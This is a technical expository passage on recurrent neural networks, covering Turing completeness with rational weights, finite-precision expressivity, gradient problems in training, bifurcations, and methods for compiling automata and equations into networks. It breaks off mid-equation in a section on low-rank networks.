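Besides imitating smooth systems, a recurrent network with exact arithmetic can run any computer program. The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, a control unit with finitely many states that reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) constructs a network of fewer than 100,000 units that simulates a universal Turing machine. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) improves the construction so that it needs only 1,058 units.

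All weights in the 1992 network are rational numbers. Its units use a clipped linear function σ, which returns 0 for negative numbers, 1 for numbers above 1, and any number in between unchanged. The number of units is fixed, so the network has to store the unlimited tape in their activities.

Siegelmann and Sontag first split the tape at the reading head into two stacks, which are lists that the machine can read and change only at the top. They write each stack as a number q in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack that holds 1, 0, 1 from the top down becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. An empty stack is 0. Each stack operation is then simple arithmetic on q.

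| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 0.859375 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | σ(4q − 2) | 1 |
| Test whether the stack holds anything | σ(4q) | 1 |
| Remove the top bit, I | 4q − 2I − 1 | 0.4375 |
| Put a 0 on top | q/4 + 1/4 | 0.46484375 |
| Put a 1 on top | q/4 + 3/4 | 0.96484375 |

Base 4 makes the top bit easy to read. If the top bit is 0, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, q lies between 3/4 and 1. No stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, so a slope of 4 is steep enough to separate the two cases completely. In ordinary binary, stacks with different top bits can have values arbitrarily close to 1/2, so no fixed slope would be enough.

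The machine must also choose between operations, which seems to require multiplying the stack by a control signal. Pollack had earlier built a universal network with multiplications and conjectured that they were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that clipping can replace them. Let the control signal c be 1 if the machine should remove the top bit and 0 if it should leave the stack alone. The new value of the stack is

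σ(4q − 2I + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c).

When c = 0, the first term is negative, so clipping sets it to zero, and the second term gives q. When c = 1, the second term is zero and the first gives 4q − 2I − 1. The complete network takes about four steps for each step of the Turing machine, plus some time to read the input.

The simulation relies on unlimited precision. Each stored bit takes two binary digits of q, so a stack of 1,000 bits needs 2,000 digits. Removing a bit multiplies any error in q by 4, and ten removals make it about a million times larger, so a network with approximate weights does not carry out the simulation even approximately.

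If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, a recurrent network can compute even functions that no Turing machine can. Siegelmann and Sontag explain that a single real weight has infinitely many digits, so it can store the answers to infinitely many questions. The network may need exponential time to find the right answer. No engineer could supply such a weight, so the result for rational weights is more informative.

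### No general method predicts such a network

Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Siegelmann and Sontag extend this result to networks. One can mechanically convert any Turing machine into a network in which one unit stays at 0 while the simulated machine runs and becomes 1 when it stops. The network's starting state encodes the machine's input. An algorithm that could always decide whether this unit ever reaches 1 would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

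Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every rational network and starting state whether the network ever reaches a fixed point. This question matters when networks serve as associative memories, in which the starting state is a cue and the final fixed point is the retrieved item. The limit holds even when the algorithm is given every weight exactly. It also holds for a single network, because the universal machine's weights stay the same and only its starting state changes from program to program.

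If a network does reach the state in question, running it for long enough will show this, but a network that has not reached it after a billion steps may still do so later. *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* describes a broader form of the problem as well established, namely that invariant sets, including attractors, are not computable in general. An invariant set is one that the update rule maps exactly onto itself.

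The theorem rules out a method that works for all networks, but it does not rule out methods for particular classes. The one-unit network can be analysed with elementary calculus, and an incrementally stable network with constant input cannot have two separate attractors. Siegelmann and Sontag note that the question is decidable for networks whose units output only 0 or 1, because these networks have finitely many states.

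### Finite precision

One objection is that real networks also have finitely many states, because a computer stores each activity with a fixed number of bits. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, start from the fact that a network with B bits of state has at most 2<sup>B</sup> configurations. Without new input, it must return to an earlier configuration after at most 2<sup>B</sup> steps, and it then repeats itself. Whether it ever reaches a given state is therefore decidable, because one can run it until it repeats.

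The objection is correct, but the resulting procedure can take far too long to run. A network of sixteen units with 32 bits each has 512 bits of state, and so up to 2<sup>512</sup> configurations, or about 10<sup>154</sup>. Checking 10<sup>18</sup> of them every second would take more than 10<sup>128</sup> years. This is the worst case for exhaustive search, and many networks settle within a few hundred steps from any given start. Useful methods of inference have to exploit such regularities rather than rely on finiteness alone.

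Finite precision also limits what a network can compute. In the usual 32-bit format, a number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for a stack of only about 12 bits in Siegelmann and Sontag's code. Computer scientists describe this limit in terms of languages, which are sets of strings that a machine has to recognise. A network with fixed precision can recognise only regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can recognise. The strings with an even number of 1s form a regular language, but the strings of correctly nested brackets do not, because the machine would have to count open brackets without limit.

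To compare two strings of n bits that arrive one after the other, a network must be in a different state after each of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible first strings, so it needs at least n bits of state. Zubić and colleagues show that one small controller handles every n if it can read and write on an external tape. The tape restores the full power of a Turing machine by supplying unlimited memory outside the digits of the network's state. If the external tool instead has a fixed, finite memory and a finite set of commands and replies, the combined system is still restricted to regular languages.

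### The computing power of recurrent language models

Interest in these questions revived when recurrent networks returned as language models. Researchers had described the same networks both as equivalent to Turing machines and as no more powerful than finite-state machines. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace the contradiction to different assumptions about arithmetic. They argue that the rules for rounding, overflow and the order of operations are part of the network a theorem describes. The order matters because, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 2<sup>24</sup>) − 2<sup>24</sup> is 0, while 1 + (2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup>) is 1. Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, run in floating point with a fixed order of operations, cannot even recognise all regular languages.

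Whether a recurrent network can solve parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an even number of 1s, can depend on the arithmetic it uses. Suppose each unit has the update x(t+1) = ax(t) + b, where the current input symbol determines a and b, and a is never negative. A larger state then never leads to a smaller result than a smaller state does, even after rounding. During a long run of 1s, the state therefore never reverses direction, and with finitely many values it eventually stops changing, whereas parity requires it to keep alternating. Nowak and colleagues prove that networks built from such units cannot solve parity in floating-point arithmetic but can do so with unsigned integers that wrap around on overflow. With 8-bit integers, adding 128 for every 1 takes the state from 0 to 128 and back to 0.

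Negative multipliers are another remedy, since multiplying the state by −1 at each 1 in the input flips its sign. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders (2026)* summarises related results by Grazzi and colleagues on linear recurrent networks, whose updates apply no nonlinear function such as tanh to the state. At finite precision, these networks cannot solve parity if all the eigenvalues of their update matrices are positive, but they can recognise any regular language if those matrices are certain products of simple matrices.

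Many recent language models use linear updates because these make training on long texts faster. Matrix multiplication is associative, so a computer can combine the updates for neighbouring words in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A text of a million words takes about 20 such rounds instead of a million successive steps. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how much computing power is lost in exchange for this speed. They let the number of bits in the state grow with the length n of the input, so their results fall between those for fixed and unlimited precision.

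| Precision of the state | What nonlinear recurrent networks can compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | At most regular languages | Nowak and colleagues |
| Grows like log n | Some of the hardest problems solvable with about log n bits of memory | Merrill and colleagues |
| Grows like a power of n | Some of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time | Merrill and colleagues |
| Unlimited, with rational weights | Everything a Turing machine can compute | Siegelmann and Sontag |

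Merrill and colleagues prove that linear networks stay within a class of problems that computers can solve in parallel almost as quickly as they can run a transformer, the standard design for language models. If certain complexity classes are different, as most researchers believe, nonlinear networks can solve problems outside that class of problems, and no implementation can make all of them as fast as linear networks. For nonlinear networks with logarithmic precision, the best known parallel method needs a number of rounds proportional to the square of log n, where n is the number of words in the text. For texts of 64,000 to a million words, that is about 16 to 20 times as many rounds as a transformer needs.

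Their training experiments agreed with the theory. Only nonlinear recurrent networks performed well on a graph connectivity problem that linear networks should be unable to solve. When the task was to multiply a long sequence of matrices, nonlinear networks and the more expressive linear designs succeeded, while transformers and Mamba, a simpler linear design, failed. The theorems alone do not show whether gradient-based training would find suitable weights, and Nowak and colleagues state this limit for their own results.

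## Searching for the weights by training (from 1992)

Training starts from arbitrary weights and improves them a little at a time. The network runs on an example, a loss function measures how far its output is from the desired one, and gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to all the weights. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so each derivative sums a weight's effects from every step back to the start of the sequence.

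### Backpropagation through time

The standard method for computing this gradient is backpropagation through time. It treats a run of T steps as a feedforward network of T layers with identical weights. A forward pass computes and stores the states h(1) to h(T), and a backward pass carries the error from the last layer to the first. If the loss E depends only on the final state, the derivative with respect to the recurrent weights is

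dE/dW = Σ<sub>k</sub> ∂E/∂h(T) · J(T) J(T−1) … J(k+1) · D(k).

Here D(k) is the direct effect of the weights on the state at step k, with the previous state held constant, and J(i) is the Jacobian of step i. The product of Jacobians converts a small change in the state at step k into the resulting change at step T.

For a single linear unit, h(t+1) = w h(t), each Jacobian is w. With w = 0.9, the product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, and with w = 1.1 it is about 14,000. In the vanishing case, the terms for recent steps survive and keep the whole gradient from becoming small. If all the D(k) are equally large and each step contributes a factor of 0.9, the last 20 steps supply 88% of the gradient. Training then adjusts the weights to use recent inputs and almost ignores older ones.

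Pascanu and colleagues give a condition under which gradients vanish in networks of many units. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if W shortens every vector by at least some fixed proportion, every Jacobian does too, and long products of Jacobians must vanish. Gradients can explode only if W stretches some vectors, but stretching alone does not guarantee an explosion, because the slope of tanh is well below 1 for units far from zero.

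When gradients explode, small changes in the weights can change the loss abruptly. After 50 steps from a starting state of 0.5, the linear unit's state is 0.5w<sup>50</sup>. Its derivative with respect to w is 0.14 at w = 0.9, 25 at w = 1 and about 2,700 at w = 1.1. A step size large enough to make progress at 0.9 moves the weight much too far at 1.1. Pascanu and colleagues therefore proposed gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient to a set length whenever it exceeds a threshold but keeps its direction. Clipping does not help with vanishing gradients. Penalising large weights also prevents explosions, but if the penalty keeps W small enough to guarantee this, the network has a single attractor and the influence of past inputs decays exponentially.

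### Bifurcations during learning

A network with small random weights usually has one stable state. If the task requires two, training has to take the network through a bifurcation. Doya (1992) pointed out in *Bifurcations in the learning of recurrent neural networks* that gradient descent can break down at such a bifurcation.

In the unit x(t+1) = 2 tanh(x(t)) + u, a small change in the constant input u can cause a large change in the final state. Suppose the unit starts at −1.915 and training adjusts u. At u = 0.530, the state settles at −0.945. At u = 0.535, just past the bifurcation at 0.533, the lower stable state no longer exists, and the unit moves to 2.51 within about a hundred steps. The derivative of the final state with respect to u is about 11 at u = 0.530, so a linear estimate of the shift is less than 0.06, but the actual shift is almost 3.5. As u approaches the bifurcation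 from below, the derivative grows without limit if the run is long enough.

Pascanu and colleagues showed that bifurcations and exploding gradients are less closely connected than this example suggests. A bifurcation need not affect the gradient, since the one at u = 0.533 does not disturb a unit resting at the upper stable state. Gradients can also explode with no bifurcation nearby. At u = 0, starting states of +0.001 and −0.001 end at +1.915 and −1.915 because they lie on opposite sides of a basin boundary. In Doya's own example, a unit with a weight of 5 and an adjustable bias, bifurcations occur at only two values of the bias, but a change of bias can carry the state across a basin boundary anywhere between those values.

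Doya suggested giving the network the right kind of dynamics before training begins, so that training doesn't have to cross a bifurcation. This requires knowing which kind is right and how to produce it. It also doesn't prevent the network's state from crossing a basin boundary.

Later work has observed bifurcations in networks as they learn. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues used an exact search for fixed points and cycles to link sudden jumps in the loss to bifurcations. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) examines a network that stores patterns as attractors. Bifurcations create these memories, but they also destroy old memories as the network learns new ones, and create spurious attractors that match no stored pattern. Avoiding all bifurcations would therefore prevent such a network from learning.

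### Storing a bit and learning to store it

In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) required a network to store information for any length of time, resist noise and learn from examples in reasonable time. They showed that gradient descent has trouble meeting all three requirements at once, even with one unit.

Their unit follows a(t) = w tanh(a(t−1)) + h(t), where h(t) is the input. With w above 1, the unit can store a bit as the sign of its state. The training algorithm could adjust the inputs for the first three steps, which had to set the bit. All later inputs were random noise. At the end, the output had to be near +0.8 for one class of sequences and −0.8 for the other. With sequences of 20 steps, training rarely succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial weight was small.

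The contraction that protects a stored bit also shrinks the gradient. Bengio and colleagues define a bit as robustly stored when the state stays in a region around an attractor where the map brings neighbouring states closer together. Bounded noise can then displace the state only by a bounded amount. Outside that region, small uncertainties grow and noise can push the state into the wrong basin. But if every step shrinks differences, the product of Jacobians tends to zero, so the gradient no longer reflects how the early inputs affected the result.

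For this unit, both effects are easy to calculate. No sequence of inputs smaller than

h* = √(w² − w) − ln(√w + √(w − 1))

can reverse the sign of a unit that starts at one of its stable states.

| Weight w | Threshold h* | Factor per step at the stable state | Product over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.020 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 1.25 | 0.078 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.17 | 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |

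A weight of 2 tolerates inputs about 26 times as large as a weight of 1.1 does, but it leaves practically no gradient after 20 steps.

In a second experiment, Bengio and colleagues set the initial weight to 1.25 and the noise variance to 0.2, and had the algorithm learn only the early inputs. Success became very rare as the sequences grew longer. This noise has a typical size of 0.45, well above the threshold of 0.078, so some failures may be due to poor storage as well as poor learning. The theorem does not depend on this experiment.

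The conflict is worse when one part of a network has to detect an event and another part has to remember it. Until the memory works, the detector's output barely affects the final error, so the detector receives almost no gradient. Once the memory works, the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the memory.

Bengio and colleagues also tried other search methods. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse result, did well on all three of their test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods. The largest network in these tests had only 25 adjustable weights. Ordinary gradient descent and two variants that rescaled each step according to the curvature of the loss did worse as the sequences grew longer. Training on short sequences first helped a great deal where the task allowed it, much as Vecoven and colleagues found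 later.

### Maps of the parameter space

The threshold h* also determines where the useful weights are. If b is a constant bias, the continuous-time unit has two stable states exactly when w is above 1 and b lies between −h* and h*, and otherwise it has one. In the plane of w and b, the settings with two stable states form a wedge whose tip is at w = 1 and b = 0. The wedge is only 0.04 wide at w = 1.1 and widens to 1.07 at w = 2.

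Beer has worked towards such maps for larger networks. The edges of the wedge are saddle-node bifurcations, which need only one parameter to reach a critical value. The tip needs two parameters to do so at once, so it is a codimension-2 bifurcation. Beer derives the conditions for the generic local codimension-2 bifurcations in continuous-time networks and works them out for circuits of one to four neurons. Several boundaries on the map meet at these points. At a Bogdanov–Takens point, for example, the boundary where two fixed points appear meets the one where a limit cycle appears, so anyone who finds the point knows that regions with quite different dynamics surround it.

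Such maps also show how likely a random setting is to have a given kind of dynamics. If w and b are drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, about 11% of settings fall in the wedge. *Estimating Saturation Volumes in CTRNNs* (Daniels, 2006) applied the same reasoning to larger networks. A unit with a very large positive or negative input is on a flat part of its S-shaped function and hardly responds to changes, so only the remaining, active units contribute to the dynamics. The chance that a random network has M active units is the total volume of the regions of parameter space where this happens, divided by the volume of the whole space.

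### Chaotic targets

Bengio and colleagues left open what happens with chaotic attractors. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2022), answered this with the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate or converge:

λ = lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) ln ‖J(T) J(T−1) … J(2)‖.

The product inside the logarithm also appears in the gradient computed by backpropagation through time, so over long runs the gradient's oldest terms grow or shrink roughly as exp(λT). Mikhaeil and colleagues proved that gradients stay bounded when a network converges to a stable fixed point or cycle. If a network has a chaotic attractor, λ is positive and the gradients diverge for almost every starting state in the attractor's basin. The proof covers both standard and gated networks.

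Networks designed to guarantee stable gradients therefore can't be chaotic. Some designs restrict the recurrent matrix to rotations and reflections, which preserve the length of every vector, and others force the network to converge. These networks can't reproduce the long-run behaviour of a chaotic target.

Teacher forcing changes the training procedure instead. In its classical form, it replaces the network's state at every step with one computed from the recorded data. The replaced state doesn't depend on the network's earlier states, so the product of Jacobians restarts at each step and cannot grow. But the network never produces more than one step on its own during training, and the gradient contains no information about slower processes.

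Mikhaeil and colleagues force the state only once every τ steps. They recommend τ = ln 2/λ, the time in which a small error doubles, and estimate λ from the data before training. For temperatures recorded at a weather station in Jena, λ was about 0.016 per step, so τ was 43 steps. Without forcing, an error signal would grow about nine-million-fold over 1,000 steps.

They tested this on the Lorenz system, a periodically driven oscillator and the weather data, using tanh, piecewise-linear and gated networks. They judged each network by the shape of its attractor and its mix of frequencies, because small errors soon ruin exact forecasts of a chaotic system. The best intervals agreed well with the formula. For the gated network on the Lorenz data, an interval of 30 steps worked well, while 5 was too short and 200 too long. Gradient clipping gave much worse results with all three networks. Cutting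 the data into windows of the right length also failed unless each window began from a state computed from the data, so the benefit does not come from shorter gradients alone.

### Gated units and fixed recurrent weights

Gated networks offer another way to preserve the gradient. The best known is long short-term memory, or LSTM, from 1997. In its common form, each unit has a memory cell c with the update

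c(t+1) = f(t) c(t) + i(t) g(t),

where g is the new content and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. Along the direct path from one cell value to the next, the Jacobian is f. With f = 1 the product stays at 1 over any distance, and with f = 0.99 it is still 0.37 after 100 steps.

A cell with f = 1 and i = 0 keeps whatever value it has, so it is a continuous attractor. A disturbance to the cell never shrinks, so Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it. The cell would also retain any noise that reached it, so the input gate has to keep noise out. Training must still learn when to open and close the gates, and it failed to do this in Vecoven and colleagues' memory task.

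Reservoir computing, which includes the echo state networks of the previous section, avoids the long product by training only the output weights. The network runs once on the training data, and linear regression finds the weighted sum of its activities that best matches the target. Mikhaeil and colleagues note that the reservoir has a large repertoire of dynamics from the start. With 1,000 units and one output, training sets 1,000 weights instead of a million.

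If the network has to generate a pattern by itself, its output z = a·tanh(x) returns to the units through fixed weights v. The units then behave as if their recurrent matrix were

W + v a<sup>T</sup>,

so adjusting the output weights a also adds an outer product to the recurrent weights. During the regression, the target can take the place of the fed-back output, which is again teacher forcing. This leaves a risk that the network will be unstable once it receives its own slightly wrong output.

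Sussillo and Abbott's FORCE learning, from 2009, feeds the network's actual output back into it during training. A fast form of least squares corrects the output weights at short intervals, which keeps the output close to the target almost from the beginning. The feedback still contains the network's own small errors, so the final weights have to work despite them. The network is usually chaotic before training, and the feedback suppresses the chaos.

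### Training only the biases

In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) studied recurrent networks that learn only their biases, while the input, recurrent and output weights are random and fixed. They proved that a wide enough network of this kind can, with probability as close to 1 as desired, approximate any system with a continuous update rule over a finite time, provided the system's state stays in a compact set.

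The proof uses units whose output is exactly zero below a threshold. The universality theorem guarantees that a small network can approximate the target, and a sufficiently wide random network almost certainly contains a group of units with nearly the same weights as that small network. Strongly negative biases switch off all the other units, and the group's biases are set to match those of the small network.

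The required width can be enormous. Suppose the small network has ten units, and each of its 100 recurrent weights must match to within 0.01 when random weights lie between −1 and 1. A given ordered group of ten units matches with probability 10<sup>−200</sup>, so a random network needs about 10<sup>20</sup> units to contain one such group on average, even without counting the input and output weights. Williams and colleagues say that their proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude and treat it only as a proof of existence.

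Their experiments used far smaller networks, one of which learned to generate a cosine. Although its weights had not changed, the biases changed the slopes of the units' response functions until the Jacobian had pairs of large complex eigenvalues, which produce oscillation.

This mechanism also tends to fail when the random recurrent weights are too small. Williams and colleagues drew these weights with standard deviation g/√n for n units, which places the eigenvalues of a large random matrix roughly within a circle of radius g. With g = 1, a network learned to reproduce a nonlinear oscillator. With g = 0.9, its output went flat after the first peak, and training generally failed for g below 1. Slopes of at most 1 cannot strengthen the feedback. Networks with trainable weights and the same number of trained parameters did not depend on g in this way.

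Bias-only networks of 1,024 units also predicted one variable of the Lorenz system 27 steps ahead, explaining more than 99% of its variance on new data. When they were fed their own predictions, they diverged from the true trajectory, as fully trained networks did. To learn to move a simulated arm to six targets, a bias-only network needed about 10,000 passes through the targets, while a fully trained network with the same number of trained parameters needed about 1,000. Fixing the weights leaves fewer unknowns, but the gradient for a bias still contains the product of Jacobians.

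### Training without unrolling

A nonlinear recurrent network normally computes its states one after another, and backpropagation through time goes back through all of them. Some recent methods instead treat the states at all time steps as unknowns and solve for them together with Newton's method, which a parallel computer can do quickly. These methods compute the same gradient, so it can still vanish or explode.

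*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) removes the long product by first working out what the network's state should be. A transformer reads the sequence up to step t all at once and compresses it into a list of numbers m(t). A second transformer has to use m(t) to predict what follows, which pushes the first to keep the information needed for that prediction. The recurrent network then learns one step at a time, computing m(t+1) from m(t) and the next input. The number of operations between an input and a later prediction no longer grows with the distance between them.

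This resembles teacher forcing at every step, with targets for the entire state, and has the same weakness. When the recurrent network runs on its own, it starts each step from its own slightly wrong state, and the errors accumulate. A second phase therefore runs the network step by step and trains it to return to the transformer's states. This phase is sequential, but the targets already contain the long-range information.

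The combined method beat backpropagation through time in every setting of five artificial tasks, including copying strings and retrieving an item from a long sequence. Recalling values from their keys remained difficult, however. On simple stories read character by character, the method needed about as much data as backpropagation through time but generally fewer sequential operations. On images of digits read pixel by pixel, where a relevant pixel may lie hundreds of steps back, it also needed less data.

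The method failed to train standard LSTMs with several recurrent layers. The transformer teacher may also limit what the recurrent network learns, because it cannot carry out some computations that a nonlinear recurrent network can. Surpassing the teacher may require further training by backpropagation through time, although on a task that required tracking a stack, the recurrent network already did better than the teacher on sequences longer than those in training.

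### Why trained dynamics collapse to a few dimensions

Gradient descent often leaves a network of hundreds of units with activity in only a few dimensions. The task may need no more, but Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, found that the form of the weight update also restricts the change. They write the effect of a small training step on the network's trajectories as

change in trajectories = −P K P*(error).

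The operator P* carries the errors backwards through time. K converts them into a weight change, and then into the resulting change in the vector field at every state the network visits. P carries these vector field changes forwards along the trajectories.

K is the bottleneck because all moments and examples share the same weights. A correction at one moment affects another only to the extent that their inputs or unit activities are similar. For a standard network, K's effective dimension is at most the effective dimension of the inputs plus that of the activities, so low-dimensional activity leads to low-dimensional corrections.

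Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 networks to remember positions on a circle through a delay, with the initial weight scale g ranging from 0 to 3. Most developed a low-dimensional ring of fixed points, regardless of g. K acted in only about seven dimensions even at g = 3, while P acted in many throughout training. In one network with g = 2.33, about 40 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in activity before training, and far fewer did afterwards. Gated networks gave similar results. With threshold units, K had a higher rank, though still very low compared with P.

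Networks with large initial weights were chaotic at first but learned faster than the others. This is compatible with the theorem of Mikhaeil and colleagues, which concerns very long runs of a network that stays chaotic, because these trials were finite and training quickly suppressed the chaos. The networks that started with larger weights still ended with higher-dimensional activity, so the initial weights influenced the solution.

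## Building a network whose dynamics are chosen in advance (from 1996)

Training searches for unknown weights. When the desired dynamics are already specified by a table of rules or an equation, one can often calculate the weights instead, and sometimes prove that the resulting network works on inputs of any length.

### Compiling a finite automaton

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol. In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) converted such tables into recurrent networks and proved that each network accepts the same strings as its automaton. Their networks are second-order, meaning that a weight multiplies the product of a unit's activity and an input, so each input symbol can have its own recurrent weights.

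Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020), in *Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs*, use a similar encoding. Each state of the automaton has its own unit, whose activity should be near 1 when the automaton is in that state and near 0 otherwise. The update is

x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = g(H(s<sub>i</sub>(t) − 1/2)).

Here s<sub>i</sub>(t) is the summed activity of all units whose states lead to state i on the current symbol. The logistic function g(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) rises from 0 to 1, and H sets how steeply it rises.

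The automaton for parity has two states, even and odd. Each unit copies its own activity when the symbol is 0 and the other unit's activity when it is 1. A steep sigmoid keeps errors small. If both activities are within ε of their ideal values, the next error is at most 1/(1 + exp(H(1/2 − ε))). For H = 6 and ε = 0.1 this is 0.083, so an error that starts below 0.1 stays below 0.1. With H = 3, each copy moves both activities at least a quarter of the way towards 1/2, and after 50 symbols the two activities differ by less than a millionth. The critical value is H = 4, where the slope of the sigmoid at its midpoint is 1, as in the single unit with w = 1.

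In a larger automaton, many states can lead to the same next state, and the inactive units for those states each add a small error to the sum. With 100 such units, ε = 0.1 is far too large, but ε = 0.001 and H = 18 are sufficient. Omlin and Giles derived a worst-case relation between the strength of the weights and the largest network that still behaves like its automaton. They tried the method on random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states.

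Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, divide each unit's range into a low, a forbidden and a high interval, as designers of digital circuits do with voltages. If every transition from low and high values produces only low and high values, the network never confuses two states. This argument works for any continuous, positive, bounded and strictly increasing activation function. Trained networks often lack this guarantee. Carrasco and colleagues describe how the states of trained networks form clear clusters on strings about as long as those in training, but the clusters blur and finally merge on longer strings.

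According to Carrasco and colleagues, Casey proved in 1996 that separate regions of state space, one for each of an automaton's states, are also necessary for a network to imitate the automaton reliably under bounded noise. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, makes some regular languages impossible to recognise.

Ordinary, first-order networks add the input to the recurrent signal instead of multiplying the two, so a single unit cannot compute the next parity. The next parity is 1 when exactly one of the old parity and the new symbol is 1, and no threshold on a weighted sum separates these cases from the others. The usual remedy is to split each state into several, one for each symbol the automaton may have just read. According to *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023), a second-order network needs n + 1 units for an automaton with n states and m symbols, while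 the best known first-order construction needs 2mn − m + 3. For 100 states and two symbols, these come to 101 and 401 units. Carrasco, Oncina and Forcada found more compact encodings for some automata.

Stogin and colleagues add a stack, which lets the network recognise nested brackets. Siegelmann and Sontag had stored a stack in the digits of one number, where each removal multiplies any error by 4. Stogin and colleagues instead give each position in the stack its own group of units. To add a symbol, every group copies the group above it, and to remove one, every group copies the group below. Each copy passes through a steep sigmoid, which keeps the errors small. They prove that if all errors are below ε before a step and H is large enough, the errors are still below ε after it, so the bound holds for strings of any length. The number of units limits the depth of the stack.

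### From an equation to a network

For a smooth system with a known equation, Trischler and D'Eleuterio train a feedforward network A s(Bx + θ) on values of the vector field at many points. The training examples are separate points rather than sequences, so the gradient contains no long product of Jacobians. Funahashi and Nakamura's rearrangement then turns the trained network into a recurrent one.

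An older method, the Neural Engineering Framework of Eliasmith and Anderson (2003), has much the same structure. It gives each neuron a random bias and a random encoder, which is a direction in the space of the target's variables. Linear regression then finds the decoders, which are output weights that combine the neurons' activities into the desired field. In the notation above, B and θ are random and only A is fitted to the target. If the neurons have a leak of strength 1, the regression must fit F(x) + x rather than F(x), because the leak subtracts x.

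The regression doesn't pass errors back through the neurons' response functions, so the method also works with neurons that fire discrete spikes. Trischler and D'Eleuterio adjust both layers and suggest that this might achieve the same accuracy with fewer neurons, but they did not compare the two methods. They showed that Funahashi and Nakamura's error bound covers one class of networks within the framework.

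One of Trischler and D'Eleuterio's examples is a forced Duffing oscillator, a damped spring that stiffens as it stretches and is pushed by a periodic force. The force follows a cosine, which solves a simple differential equation, so they built one network with 4 hidden units for the force and another with 10 for the spring, and added the first network's output to the second. The largest field error was 0.0054. Over 40 units of time, the combined network deviated from the true trajectories by at most about 0.028.

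They used 16 million sample points for this system, equivalent to 4,000 along each of two axes. The same density in ten dimensions would require about 10<sup>36</sup> points. A smooth field may need far fewer, but the method is best suited to systems with few variables, even when their equations are known exactly.

### Low-rank networks

The recurrent matrix BA of a network built in this way has low rank. The simplest low-rank network has N units and the connection matrix

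W = m n<sup>T</sup>/N,

where m and n are lists of N numbers, so that the weight from unit j to unit i is m<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>/N. The recurrent input to unit i is then m<sub>i</sub> times a sum that is the same for every unit. All recurrent input points along m, and any part of the state that does not lie along m decays through the leak. What remains has the form x<sub>i</sub> = k m<sub>i</sub>. Substituting this into the continuous-time equation with τ = 1 and dividing by m<sub>i</sub> gives

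dk/dt = −k + (1/N) Σ n<sub>i</sub> φ(m<sub>i</sub>k),

where φ is the activation function, here tanh. One number, k, now describes the activity of the whole network.

The sum is a feedforward network with one hidden layer, input weights m<sub>i</sub> and output weights n<sub>i</sub>/N. It has no biases, so with tanh it can produce only flows that have opposite values at k and −k. A constant input I<sub>i</sub> to each unit changes φ(m<sub>i</sub>k) to φ(m<sub>i</sub>k + I<sub>i</sub>) and supplies the missing biases, which do not fade as those in Funahashi and Nakamura's network do. By the 1989 theorem, the network can then approximate any continuous one-dimensional flow on a bounded interval, given a suitable choice of m, n and I for that flow.

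For example, suppose we want a memory with three stable states, at k = 0, 1 and 2. The flow −k + 1 + ½ tanh(10k − 5) + ½ tanh(10k − 15) has these stable states because its last three terms form a staircase with steps at 0.5 and 1.5. Three units are enough to produce this flow.

| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 | From unit 3 | Constant input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To unit 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| To unit 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | −15 |
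| To unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Unit 3 settles at 10, where tanh is practically 1, and supplies the constant term. Each of the other two units produces one step. A disturbance shrinks at a rate of almost 1 near each stable state, but grows at a rate of 4 at k = 0.5 and k = 1.5.

If the connection matrix is the sum of R such products, the dynamics reduce to R variables, and the same argument applies to R-dimensional flows. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of choosing only the statistics of the weights. Each unit in their networks belongs to a population, and its entries in m and n are drawn from that population's Gaussian distribution.

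With one population, rank one and zero means, the equation for a very large network becomes

dk/dt = −k + σ G(k) k,

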